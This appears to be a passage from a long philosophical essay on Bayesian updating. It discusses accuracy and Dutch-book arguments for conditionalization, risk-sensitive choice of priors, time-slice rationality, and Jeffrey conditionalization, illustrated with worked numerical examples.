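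She should expect hindsight regret of 0.125, the difference between 0.21 and 0.085. After a positive result she will judge her old credence worse than her new one by 0.25, and after a negative result by 0.0625. Weighting these amounts by the probabilities of the two results gives 0.125. She knows before the survey that she will be dissatisfied with 0.3 whatever it finds, but she doesn't know whether she will think it was too low or too high, so she has no reason to change it yet.

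Pettigrew and Briggs object that this argument gives a special role to the prior the agent uses to evaluate its plans. If that prior is poor, it is unclear why evaluations based on it should matter. They also note that some decision theorists reject the rule of maximizing expected value. Their own argument avoids both problems by scoring the prior and the plan together and comparing the totals in every possible world.

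For example, suppose the farmer has a credence of 0.3 and plans to move to 0.8 whatever the survey finds. If we score only her credence in water, and add the scores before and after the survey, her total inaccuracy is 0.53 if there is water and 0.73 if there isn't. If she instead held a credence of 0.55 at both times, the totals would be 0.405 and 0.605. She would do better by 0.125 either way, so we can see the fault in her combination without knowing how probable water is. Pettigrew and Briggs prove that something like this happens whenever an agent's plan fails to conditionalize its prior: some other prior and plan, taken together, are more accurate in every state. (A Dutch book argument reaches a similar conclusion with sure losses of money.)

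This dominance argument rules out certain combinations of a prior and an updating plan, but it does not determine which of the two the farmer should change. She could keep the 0.3 and plan to conditionalize, or she could drop the 0.3. The argument also gives no reason to prefer one coherent prior to another, since an agent who plans to conditionalize avoids this kind of defeat with any of them.

Part of Pettigrew and Briggs's original theorem is false. They had stated that if an agent has a coherent prior and plans to conditionalize it, no alternative is at least as accurate in every state and more accurate in some. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, gives a counterexample with three possible states. The agent assigns credence 0 to the first and 1/2 to each of the others, and it will learn whether the first is true. Conditionalization doesn't restrict how the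 agent responds to evidence to which it assigned credence 0, so it could plan to become certain of the second state if it learns that the first is true. A plan to become certain of the first instead is just as accurate in the other two states and more accurate in the first, where its Brier score is 0 and the original plan's is 4. Nielsen proves a corrected theorem, which still rules out every plan that fails to conditionalize.

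### Choosing after the evidence arrives

An agent chooses an updating plan before it gets the evidence, and it might reconsider the plan afterward. If it then evaluates posteriors in the ordinary way, by their expected score under its old credences, a strictly proper score will rank those old credences best. The agent would therefore keep them and ignore what it had learned. Pettigrew discusses several ways to avoid this absurd result in his book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022).

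The first is to consider only posteriors that are certain of the evidence, and choose the best of them according to the old credences. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew explored this method in 2010, but it doesn't lead to conditionalization. If an agent has credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in three possibilities and learns that the third is false, the method divides the 0.3 equally between the other two, which gives 0.65 and 0.35. Conditionalization preserves their ratio and gives 0.71 and 0.29. Pettigrew now considers Ben Levinstein's critique of the method decisive.

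Leitgeb and Pettigrew's other proposal was to leave out the states that the evidence rules out when calculating expected accuracy. This does yield conditionalization, because the weights on the remaining states are proportional to the agent's credences given the evidence. Dmitri Gallow objected that the usual arguments for maximizing expected value do not extend to a sum with some of the states missing. He suggested keeping every state but changing the agent's values, so that all credence functions count as equally good wherever the evidence is false. Those states then don't affect the choice, and the result is again conditionalization. Pettigrew adopts Gallow's version in the book, but in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) he returns to the version he developed with Leitgeb.

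One might still ask why the old credences should matter, since they assign some probability to states the agent now knows to be false. Pettigrew answers that once the agent's values have changed in the way Gallow describes, the old credences no longer rank best when the agent uses them to evaluate themselves, and the same evaluation shows which credences should replace them.

### What the argument leaves unexamined

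On any of these approaches, the agent stops caring about accuracy in states that its evidence has ruled out, which limits what it can conclude about its prior. Suppose another farmer's prior would also have led to a credence of 0.8 after a positive survey, but to 0.99 after a negative one. Before the survey, our farmer would have expected an inaccuracy of 0.674 from the other farmer's responses and 0.085 from her own. After the positive result, she gives a negative one a credence of 0, so the two priors tie. She can use her present credences to endorse how her prior handled the evidence she received, but not to judge how it would have handled any other evidence.

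The argument also requires only that the prior be coherent. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, imagines an "irrational Ira" who has been certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese. As long as his other credences fit with this one, he is coherent, and no evidence logically consistent with his belief will change his mind. He expects the inaccuracy of his own credence to be 0 and that of everyone else's to be close to 1.

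Beddor also describes a version of Ira who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green each time he sees a green one. Suppose his credence after n green emeralds is 1/(n + 2), while an ordinary inductive reasoner's is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eleven green emeralds, Ira's credence that the twelfth will be green is 1/13. He sees that nearly all his earlier forecasts were bad, so he has much hindsight regret. But he expects the inductive reasoner's 12/13 to do worse than his own credence by (11/13)², or about 0.72. He will never conclude that he should have been reasoning inductively, however many green emeralds he sees.

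The inductive reasoner thinks just as badly of Ira's credence, and they can't both be right about which of them is closer to the truth. So an agent's approval of its own prior is no evidence that the prior is good. The argument shows that an agent with coherent standards will keep them when it judges them by those same standards, but the agent can still be badly wrong.

Beddor's remedy is to count a prior as justified if it reliably tracks the world across relevantly similar situations, whatever the agent thinks of it. Ira's prior would be unjustified by this standard, but Ira would still use the same credences to judge which priors are reliable. A critic of the no-regret argument may say that using a prior to judge itself begs the question. At the least, the argument gives no support to a prior that someone already doubts.

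### Other ways to score credences

The third step of the argument assumes a strictly proper score, but some philosophers have proposed values that don't fit such a score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an objection from Levinstein, who argues that the importance of being accurate about something can depend on how things turn out. For example, a person's well-being matters much more to someone who has met them and fallen in love with them than if the two had never met.

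Suppose the farmer thinks accuracy about the water matters four times as much if the field is dry. Her own credence is 0.8, but she then expects a credence of 0.5 to give the best result. She will also have regret of standards, because she will think that the neighbour who started at 0.1 and is now at 0.51 had a better prior than she did.

But she couldn't settle at 0.5 either. With that credence and the same weights, she would expect the best result from 0.2, and once at 0.2 she would expect it from about 0.06. Her credence would keep falling towards 0 without her learning anything. It seems more sensible to blame the score than the prior, at least if the score is meant to guide her choice of credences.

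James Joyce defends strict propriety on related grounds. He argues that every coherent credence function is the only rational response to some possible body of evidence. If a score allowed an agent with those credences to regard some alternative as equally good, the agent could rationally switch to it, so the original credences would not be the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. Ira's case makes the first premise harder to accept, since it is difficult to think of evidence to which his credences would be the only rational response.

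Graham Oddie uses the flag of Suriname, which has one star, to raise a different problem. Suppose one person splits her credence equally between two stars and three, and another is certain that there are two. Over the three propositions, the first person's Brier score is 1.5 and the second's is 2, where a lower score is more accurate. Oddie thinks the second person is nearer the truth, because two is closer to one than three is. If he is right, an agent could reasonably want its credences to have something that the Brier score doesn't measure. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, also doubt that accuracy is the only epistemic value. An agent that accepts other values could grant that its prior led to the credences with the best expected accuracy and still prefer another prior.

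### Choosing credences by attitude to risk

An agent with no credences cannot calculate the expected accuracy of anything, so it needs another way to choose its initial prior. In his book, Pettigrew proposes basing the choice on the agent's attitude to risk. The agent decides how much weight to give the best outcome, the second best and so on down to the worst, with weights that add up to 1. For each possible prior, it works out how accurate that prior would be in each state, ranks the results from best to worst and takes their weighted sum. It then adopts a prior with the highest total. He calls this rule the Generalised Hurwicz Criterion, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz.

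Agents that give enough weight to bad outcomes must spread their credence evenly. Those that give more weight to good outcomes may adopt uneven priors, and every coherent prior is permissible for some set of weights.

Pettigrew then asks why the agent shouldn't choose its posterior in the same way. Suppose there are three states, and the agent gives weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to the best, middle and worst outcomes. It must start with a credence of 1/3 in each state. It then learns that the third state is false, and applies the rule again to the credence functions that are certain of this. The rule now requires 0.55 in one remaining state and 0.45 in the other, and the agent may choose which gets more. Nothing it has learned favours either state, and conditionalization would give each 0.5. The rule goes wrong because it gives most weight to accuracy in the third state, which the agent has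 just ruled out. By the dominance theorem, some other combination of prior and plan would have been more accurate in every state.

Applying the rule once, to priors and plans together, ensures that the agent conditionalizes. But the right prior then depends on what the agent will learn, and an agent at the beginning of its life usually has no idea what that will be. For example, with weights of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, the agent should start with equal credences if it will learn exactly which state is true. If it will learn only whether the third state is true, and uses the Brier score, it should start with about 0.33, 0.43 and 0.24.

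Pettigrew concludes that the agent should use the risk rule once, to choose its prior, and then maximize expected accuracy, which leads to conditionalization. Sophie Horowitz asks what could justify switching from a risk-sensitive rule to one that isn't. Pettigrew replies that the prior already reflects the agent's attitude to risk, so using a risk-sensitive rule again would count that attitude twice.

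He argues differently in a blog post, *Taking risks and picking posteriors*. An agent that was sensitive to risk when it chose its prior, he says, would naturally remain so once it had probabilities, perhaps by following Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. Greaves and Wallace's proof does not work for such an agent, so he relies on the dominance argument instead.

In *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) consider risk-sensitive agents that follow Buchak's theory. When such an agent chooses an updating plan in advance, the argument from accuracy supports a rule other than conditionalization. When it chooses a posterior after the evidence has arrived, and considers only the states that are still possible, the argument supports conditionalization. They conclude that risk-sensitive agents should conditionalize if accuracy gives them any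 guidance about updating.

The reply about double counting is persuasive if the agent's attitude to risk never changes. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, asks why only the agent's initial attitude should count. Suppose an agent that likes risk starts with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three states. It learns that the third state is false, updates its credences in the other two to 0.625 and 0.375, and later becomes cautious. On Pettigrew's view, its credences must still reflect its earlier attitude to risk.

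Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead choose its prior again at each time, based on its present attitude to risk, and conditionalize that prior on all its evidence. The cautious agent would then choose an even prior and move to 0.5 and 0.5. It would have regret of standards, even though its credences of 0.625 and 0.375 had given it no reason to prefer any others. The drawback, according to Schwarz, is that an agent that likes risk has several permissible priors and no grounds for choosing between them, so it could switch from 0.625 to 0.375 and back without new evidence or a change of attitude.

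## Whether rationality requires keeping to an earlier prior

If an agent picks a new prior whenever its attitude to risk changes, as Schwarz suggests, its initial prior no longer determines its later credences. The determination thesis covers only agents that follow conditionalization, so its importance depends on whether rationality requires agents to conditionalize. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Bayes's theorem only relates probabilities to each other, and that we need a further normative theory to establish when an agent's later credences ought to equal its earlier conditional ones. The accuracy arguments offer one such theory, and an older argument is based on the agent's betting losses.

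### A sure loss for an announced rule

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but together guarantee a loss. Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that an agent's credences at any one time must obey the probability axioms. David Lewis extended the method to changes of credence, and Paul Teller published Lewis's argument in 1973. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* (Howson 1993) gives a simplified version, which also works against the farmer who is looking for water.

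Before the survey, her credence in a positive result is 1/3, and her credence in water given a positive result is 0.8. She announces that after a positive result she will move only to 0.6. A bookmaker who hears this offers her three deals:

1. Before the survey, she pays $240 for a ticket that pays $300 if there is water. If the survey is negative, she gets her $240 back.
2. Also before the survey, she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $60 if the survey is positive.
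3. If the survey is positive, she sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $300 if there is water, and he gives her $180 for it.

Each price is fair by her credences at the time of the deal, since $240 is 0.8 of $300, $20 is a third of $60, and $180 is 0.6 of $300.

| What happens | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive survey, water | +$60 | +$40 | −$120 | −$20 |
| Positive survey, no water | −$240 | +$40 | +$180 | −$20 |
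| Negative survey | $0 | −$20 | no deal | −$20 |

She loses $20 whatever happens. After a positive result, the first and third deals cancel except for the $60 difference in price, and she recovers $40 of that from the second. If she had announced a move to 0.9, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of every deal. If she had announced 0.8, the two prices would have matched and he could not have made money this way. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden has the bookmaker add a cent each time he offers deals, so that the agent strictly prefers to accept.

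### A change of mind that nobody announced

The Dutch book works only if the bookmaker knows in advance that the farmer will move to 0.6. Suppose instead that she has no rule, and he makes the first two deals hoping she will do so. The survey is positive and she moves to 0.9. The ticket in the third deal now costs him $270, and buying it would leave her $70 ahead. If he doesn't buy it, they have an ordinary gamble, which she wins if there is water. An agent risks a Dutch book only if she fixes a rule beforehand. As Howson notes, an agent who has already learned the evidence can adopt any coherent credences without exposing herself to one.

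In *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, Fuchs and Schack (2018) describe an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each, sees the market differently the next day, and sells them at $18. He has lost $1,000, but cutting his losses is not irrational. He would have been foolish only if he had been certain on the first day that he would value the shares at $18 on the second. Fuchs and Schack need a similar assumption to derive conditionalization from betting arguments, namely that the agent is already certain what credence she will adopt if she learns the evidence.

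Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the standard Dutch book arguments apply only to credences that an agent holds at the same time. The farmer's conditional credence of 0.8 is the price she considers fair today for a ticket with a refund. She may consider a different price fair tomorrow and still be coherent on both days, as long as each day's credences obey the axioms.

In one of Fuchs and Schack's examples, conditionalizing looks foolish. A physicist measures the polarization of 4,000 photons and records the results as zeros and ones. His prior treats their order as irrelevant, and about half of them are zeros, so if he conditionalizes, he will bet at nearly even odds on the next digit. Then he notices that the results match the first 4,000 binary digits of pi. He now wants to bet with a credence of 0.99 that the next digit will match too. He had not planned for this, so no bookmaker could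 have arranged a sure loss for him. A defender of the rule who replies that his prior was poor, because it ignored the possibility that a colleague was playing a joke, concedes that he has a good reason to abandon it.

Howson doubts that the Dutch book reveals an inconsistency even in the farmer who announces her rule. Someone who believes one thing today and the opposite tomorrow does not contradict himself, because he never believes both at once. Similarly, the farmer never considers both prices fair at the same time. Trading at both would be foolish, but she can refuse to. Howson also describes someone who is certain of something but fears that a brain lesion will make her doubt it tomorrow. Her present credence is still 1, even on the supposition that it will be 0.7 tomorrow. If she wakes up with 0.7, she will have broken conditionalization. She can foresee this and a bookmaker could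 exploit it, yet her present credences are a sensible response to the danger.

Other philosophers have questioned whether a sure loss over time shows irrationality. Jon Williamson argues in *Objective bayesianism, bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism* that in some circumstances a bookmaker can exploit an agent however she changes her credences. A Dutch book argument of the same form also supports Reflection, the principle that people should defer to the credences they expect to have later, but Reflection has well-known counterexamples. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate sound arguments of this kind from unsound ones. Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that the test's standard for coherence is too strict and that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) rejects the Dutch book argument for Reflection but argues that,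 under suitable conditions, it is irrational to carry out a change of credence that violates the principle. He derives conditionalization as a special case.

Howson thinks conditionalization describes how an ideal reasoner responds to evidence, at least when the evidence is not about the reasoner's own future opinions. His argument uses a simple fact about probability. Let P be the farmer's old credence function and P′ her new one. Once she is certain of the evidence E, her new credence in H is the same as her new conditional credence:

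P′(H) = P′(H | E).

The farmer has therefore followed conditionalization if P′(H | E) = P(H | E), that is, if learning E has not changed her view of how strongly E supports H. An ideal reasoner would have worked this out beforehand and would have no reason to change it. But the farmer might realise after seeing the survey that she had misjudged what a positive result would mean. The derivation assumes that her evidential standards stay the same, so it gives her no reason to keep them if she has come to doubt them.

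### Forecasts that could come from a single prior

Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, proves a theorem in the spirit of Hacking's point. Suppose that every morning until some fixed date, a weather forecaster announces a positive probability for each possible sequence of wet and dry days that remains. Nobody knows his later forecasts at the start, so nobody can set up an ordinary Dutch book against him. Vovk therefore adapts a weaker test from Lewis. The forecaster is dynamically incoherent if someone could bet against him in a way that never loses money and that makes money on the actual forecasts and weather. Vovk proves that the forecaster is never incoherent in this sense, no matter how he changes his forecasts.

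For any series of forecasts and any series of outcomes, the proof constructs a single larger prior over the weather and some additional signals. With positive probability, conditionalizing this prior on the weather and the signals yields those forecasts and outcomes. A way of betting that never lost and sometimes won would have a positive expected profit under the larger prior. But every bet is fair under that prior, so the expected profit must be zero.

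The additional signals are realistic in this case, because a forecaster such as the UK's Met Office receives data from weather stations around the world overnight. Whether it rained yesterday is only a small part of what it has learned. A forecaster with limited computing power may also keep processing old data. An outsider who sees only the forecasts and the weather can't distinguish a forecaster that conditionalizes on private information from one that keeps replacing its prior. So if we allow for hidden evidence, some prior will fit any series of credences of this kind.

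Vovk proposes a stricter test. A sceptic starts with $1, may never go into debt, and tries to discredit a forecaster by getting rich on bets priced at the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose successive forecasts put the probability of rain on Friday at 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The sceptic spends his dollar on ten tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, and sells them for $9 after the second forecast. He then spends the $9 on 90 tickets for a dry Friday, sells them for $81 after the third forecast, and makes one more round of bets to reach $729. If the forecasts came from conditionalizing a single prior, the probability of his reaching $729 would be at most 1 in 729. Large swings therefore count against the forecaster, but they never prove that he abandoned his prior. A single revision from 0.8 to 0.9 would earn the sceptic only 12.5 cents on his dollar, so an agent could occasionally change its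 standards modestly without doing badly on this test.

### Rationality at a single time

Hedden thinks rationality doesn't require the farmer's later credences to fit her earlier ones. He imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who believes in many universes at breakfast, switches to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics by mid-morning, and changes his mind twice more that day, all without new evidence. Frank seems irrational, although a conference of physicists who disagree about the same interpretations does not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence while Frank has the same evidence all day, not because people have to agree with their own past opinions in a way that they needn't agree with other people's.

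According to Hedden, what a person ought to believe at a time doesn't directly depend on what she believes at other times. Her past opinions matter only through their effects on her present state of mind, for example if she remembers them. One of his arguments uses a case in which a woman enters a machine in New York that destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Conditionalization ties the Los Angeles duplicate to the woman's old credences only if the two are the same person, and philosophers disagree about whether they are. Hedden thinks we can know what the duplicate ought to believe without settling this, because knowing her evidence is enough.

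Another of his arguments uses a case from Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians will replace her memory with a false memory of the mountains when she arrives. She goes by the mountains, and on the way she is certain of this because she can see them. Once she arrives, she would remember mountains whichever way she had come, so her credence that she came by the mountains ought to fall to 0.5. But she has learned nothing new, so conditionalization requires her to stay certain.

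Hedden thinks the diachronic Dutch book begs the question against his view. Given the bookmaker's extra cents, before the survey the farmer prefers to accept the first two deals whatever she does later, and after the survey she prefers to accept the third whatever she did earlier. At each time, she would prefer that she refuse what she is offered at the other time. Her situation has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what they think is best and both end up with a result they like less than another they could have had. We do not usually conclude that either prisoner was irrational. The Dutch book argument assumes that we should judge one person at two times differently from two people, which Hedden denies.

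Hedden argues that Frank can't have been right to hold four different opinions on the same evidence, because any total body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. On his view, each person should have the credences that result from conditionalizing the one rational prior on all her present evidence. If her evidence only grows, her credences will change just as the ordinary rule requires. But someone who started with a different prior should abandon it, however long she has held it. Hedden admits that attempts to pick out the rational prior by formal principles have failed, and he thinks that substantive standards, such as simplicity and explanatory power, must determine it instead.

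Hedden mentions a weaker alternative for philosophers who think that the same evidence can permit several sets of credences. They could say that it is irrational to plan, or be disposed, to abandon one's present credences, but permissible to abandon them unplanned. This fits the Dutch book argument well, because the bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit only if he knows about the change in advance.

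### Discarding evidence

In *Don't Stop Believing*, Carr objects that if only the present matters to rationality, it is permissible to discard evidence. Suppose a man with strong views about whether capital punishment deters crime reads a study that counts against them. He then involuntarily loses every belief about the study, and his opinion is not lastingly affected. His beliefs may fit the evidence he has at each moment. Carr considers this a standard example of irrationality, which we can recognise only by comparing the man's beliefs at different times.

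Carr also imagines an agent whose beliefs all change at random every minute, although she is perfectly coherent at each instant. Asked where she is from, she answers Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. On Hedden's view she could be ideally rational, but Carr thinks she is plainly doing worse than someone with more stable beliefs. Hedden considers a similar case, in which a demon keeps changing someone's experiences and erasing the memory of the changes. He calls the resulting beliefs bizarre and unfortunate but not irrational. The two disagree partly about whether evidence a person has lost still counts as her evidence.

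They also disagree about how demanding the norms should be. It seems harsh to call people irrational for forgetting what they had for breakfast. Carr replies that we regard believing all the logical consequences of one's beliefs as an ideal, even though nobody does it. People can fall short of an ideal without being at fault. Norms can also come in levels. Drivers should avoid speeding tickets, but if they get one, they should pay it. Similarly, an agent should be coherent both at each time and over time, but if she can't manage both, she should at least be coherent now.

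Sometimes it might even be worth giving up evidence. Carr discusses an example based on one by David Christensen. Two colleagues think a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of heads. After one toss, the first learns that it landed heads, and the second learns only which kind of coin it is. The first now has a credence of 0.6 that the coin is biased. She could use a device that would replace her credences with her colleague's, but she would lose her knowledge of the toss. Using the Brier score for credences about the bias and the toss, she expects an inaccuracy of 0.24 if she keeps her own credences and about 0.14 if she swaps. This is compatible with her expecting her own credences to do better than any particular alternative, because she doesn't know which credences she would get. But conditionalization forbids her to lose information. Carr leaves open whether a defender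 of norms across time should deny that the swap is an epistemic improvement or adopt a more permissive norm than conditionalization.

These cases mainly support a duty to keep one's evidence, which is different from a duty to keep one's prior. The physicist who notices the digits of pi remembers every photon but still wants to change how he responds to them. Carr explores a stronger norm that would cover him, on which agents should change their beliefs only by updating on new evidence. But the case of the man who forgets the study doesn't support that norm, because his fault is that he lost the evidence.

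### Stuck with your prior

If conditionalization is binding, an agent must keep to her prior even if it is a bad one. The "Stuck with Your Prior" argument, which Lin adapts from James Joyce, uses this to object to any norm on priors beyond coherence, because an agent whose prior violates the norm could obey it only by changing her credences without new evidence, which conditionalization forbids.

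The Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known physical chances, illustrates Lin's reply that this argument proves too much. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin that she knows to be fair, and she notices that her credence in heads is 0.7. Few Bayesians would accept the argument's implication that she must not correct it to 0.5 on the spot, and that we should reject the Principal Principle for requiring her to.

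In the other reply, Lin distinguishes norms about how things ought ideally to be from norms about what to do when they are not ideal. There ought to be no war, but that gave Churchill no guidance once he had to choose between war and a dishonour that would lead to war anyway. Lin reads the Bayesian norms as describing an ideal in which an agent has a good prior and conditionalizes it. Someone with a bad prior has already missed the ideal, and the norms give her no guidance on which of them to violate next. Even if an independent argument showed that she should stick to conditionalization, the norm on priors would still be genuine. She would then have regret of standards without being allowed to act on it.

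Some Bayesians have not given conditionalization priority when an agent thinks of a new theory. Lin cites advice from de Finetti and Savage, both subjective Bayesians, that a scientist in this position should set her credences as if she had considered the theory from the start and had conditionalized ever since. To follow this advice, she has to change her credences without new evidence.

### Repairing a mistake

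Pruss (2021) points out in *Is it permissible to fix cognitive mistakes?* that ordinary errors raise the same difficulty. Suppose the farmer means to conditionalize on the positive survey but makes an arithmetic mistake and ends up at 0.6 instead of 0.8. The next day she finds the mistake. Moving to 0.8 now would also break the rule, since she has no new evidence about the water.

According to Pruss, a subjective Bayesian can't justify the correction. If the farmer had started at about 0.14 instead of 0.3, a positive survey would have taken her to 0.6, and subjective Bayesians permit that starting point too. Her credence of 0.6 is therefore no worse in itself than 0.8, and correcting it would only violate conditionalization a second time. The usual arguments for conditionalization, including the Dutch book, now apply to her new credences. Pruss thinks she should obviously fix the mistake,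 and counts this against subjective Bayesianism. A subjective Bayesian could perhaps reply by extending de Finetti and Savage's advice to arithmetic, so that the farmer should adopt the credences she would have had if she had always conditionalized correctly. But the Bayesian would then have to explain why she should still be bound by the prior she happened to start with.

Objective Bayesians consider some priors impermissible. Pruss suggests that they allow an agent to depart from conditionalization to reach credences that a permissible prior could have produced from all its evidence. He compares impermissible credences to stolen property, which a person should give back even after having it for some time. This exception also covers an agent that realises its initial prior is impermissible before receiving any evidence, so it directly answers the "Stuck with Your Prior" argument.

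The exception is less useful for the farmer's arithmetic. If exactly one prior is permissible, hers is almost certainly not that one, since people seem to start with about as many different priors as there are people. Correcting her sum would then take her from one impermissible credence to another. If many priors are permissible, one of them might have led to 0.6, and the exception would not justify changing her credence. Pruss concludes that she has reason to correct the mistake only if she can be fairly confident that the prior she started with was permissible, or at least closer to permissible than any prior that would have led her to 0.6.

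## Updating rules with inputs the prior does not supply

Conditionalization applies when an agent becomes certain of a proposition, but experience often changes people's opinions without making them certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, Jeffrey conditionalization. Under this rule, the initial prior and a list of learned propositions don't determine the agent's later credences, because the rule also requires numbers that neither supplies.

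### Uncertain evidence

A guest leaving a party sees a jacket in a dark hallway and wonders whether it is her sister's. Her credence that it is her sister's is 0.9 given that it is green, and 0.2 given that it isn't. At first, her credence that it is green is 0.5, so her credence that it is her sister's is 0.55. Then a glimpse of the jacket raises her credence that it is green to 0.7.

Jeffrey's rule starts with a list of possibilities, E1, E2 and so on, exactly one of which is true, and takes the agent's new credences in them as given. If these new credences, or weights, are w1, w2 and so on, the new credence in any hypothesis H is

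P(H | E1) × w1 + P(H | E2) × w2 + ...

For the guest, this comes to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.69. If the glimpse had lowered her credence in green to 0.4, the result would have been 0.48, even though her prior is the same in both cases. A credence of 1 in green would give 0.9, as ordinary conditionalization does.

The rule keeps the conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.2 fixed, a requirement that philosophers call Rigidity. Her prior therefore confines the result to the range from 0.2 to 0.9 and determines which credence results from each weight, but it does not supply the weight. Her original credence of 0.5 in green does not appear in the formula, although it may have influenced the weight. If a better look lowers her credence in green from 0.7 to 0.4, the result is 0.48, as it would be if she had never held 0.7.

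*A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley 2012) shows that several updating rules follow from the same two principles. The new credences must fit what the agent has experienced, and the agent must not change any credences that the experience does not constrain. The rules differ only in what the experience supplies. In Adams revision, it supplies a new conditional credence. For example, someone might persuade the guest that a green jacket would be weaker evidence than she had thought.

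| Rule | What comes from outside | What the guest keeps | New credence that it is her sister's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization | The jacket is green | 0.9 if green | 0.90 |
| Jeffrey conditionalization | A credence of 0.7 in green | 0.9 if green, 0.2 if not | 0.69 |
| Adams revision | A credence of 0.6 that it is her sister's if it is green | 0.5 in green, 0.2 if not green | 0.40 |

Dietrich and colleagues let any constraint on the new credences count as an experience. The strongest constraint specifies the whole new credence function, whatever the agent believed before. The prior therefore has less influence on the new credences when experiences can constrain them more tightly.

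Rigidity is a substantial assumption. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) derive the main Bayesian norms from the aim of minimizing inaccuracy, but find that Jeffrey's rule follows only if they assume Rigidity from the start. Jonathan Weisberg argues that Rigidity also prevents agents from responding properly to later discoveries. Suppose the guest has a credence of 0.1 that the hallway lighting is tinted, and considers this independent of the jacket's colour. If the glimpse changes only her credence in green, and Rigidity holds, the lighting and the colour remain independent for her. When the host tells her that the lighting is tinted, her credence in green will therefore stay at 0.7, although she no longer has any reason to trust the glimpse.

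A natural reply is that she should have applied the rule to a longer list of possibilities, which covered the lighting as well as the colour. Suppose the glimpse gives her these weights:

| | Green | Not green |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lighting | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Tinted lighting | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Her credence in green is still 0.7, but it falls back to 0.5 if she learns that the lighting is tinted. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) similarly objects that Weisberg's argument depends on a strong assumption about which possibilities the rule applies to. A drawback of this reply is that the experience has to supply four numbers instead of two, and more if the guest should also consider whether her eyes are working or whether she is dreaming.

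### Where the weights come from

Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain why the guest's new credence in green should be 0.7. The glimpse can't determine this number by itself, because someone who was already fairly sure that the jacket was green should end up more confident after the same glimpse. In 1978, Hartry Field suggested that an experience determines the factor by which to multiply the odds. The guest's odds on green went from 1:1 to 7:3, so the glimpse multiplied them by 7/3. The same glimpse would move someone who began at 0.2 to about 0.37.

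Field's proposal also addresses the problem that an agent's final credences can depend on the order of updates. Suppose a man has credence 0.3 that it is raining in both of two neighbouring towns, 0.3 that it is raining in neither, 0.2 that it is raining only in the northern town, and 0.2 that it is raining only in the southern town. He phones the northern town, hears what may be rain, and raises his credence in rain there from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises his credence for the southern town to 0.52. He then phones the southern town and moves to 0.6 for it, which raises his credence for the northern town to about 0.615. Had he made the calls in the opposite order, he would have ended at 0.6 for the northern town and about 0.615 for the southern one.

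These numbers come from Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), which reports that Jeffrey himself considered this kind of order-dependence a flaw. If each call instead multiplies the odds on rain in that town by 1.5, the man's credence in rain ends up at about 0.62 for both towns, whatever the order of the calls. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended this method, which treats the experience as "virtual evidence" that has a likelihood ratio but doesn't correspond to any proposition in the agent's prior.

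Daniel Garber objected to Field's proposal by pointing out that the guest might look again and have exactly the same experience. If each glimpse multiplies her odds by 7/3, two glimpses raise her credence to 0.84 and ten raise it above 0.999. But she should learn almost nothing from looking again at the same jacket in the same bad light.

In *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, Schwarz draws a more general conclusion from this case. Suppose two people both have a credence of 0.7 that the jacket is green, one because she has just glimpsed it and the other because of something her sister said. If both now glimpse it, only the second should become more confident. So the right weight depends on the agent's earlier experiences as well as her present credences and new experience. Even if the first person remembers her earlier glimpse, on Jeffrey's view she isn't certain of any description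 of it detailed enough to show that the new one adds nothing. Schwarz doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but if it is right, an agent's complete credence function and latest experience together don't determine what it should believe next.

### Redescribing a shift as conditionalization

A defender of the determination thesis might reply that the guest did become certain that she had an experience of a particular kind, even if she couldn't describe it. If her prior had covered such experiences, she could have conditionalized on this one. In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out when a change of credence can be redescribed in this way as conditionalization. Such redescription is now called superconditioning.

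Dietrich and colleagues describe an Olympic sprinter who has a credence of 0.25 that he will win. Before the race he has an overwhelming feeling of strength, and his credence rises to 0.75. If his prior covers only winning and losing, it contains no proposition that would produce this change by conditionalization. But we can construct a larger prior that does:

| | Feels strong | Does not feel strong | Total |
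|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Loses | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The totals match his original credences, and conditionalizing on the feeling of strength gives 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75.

Let P be the old credence function and P′ the new one. Diaconis and Zabell proved that such a larger prior exists if and only if there is some number B such that, for every possibility ω,

P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω).

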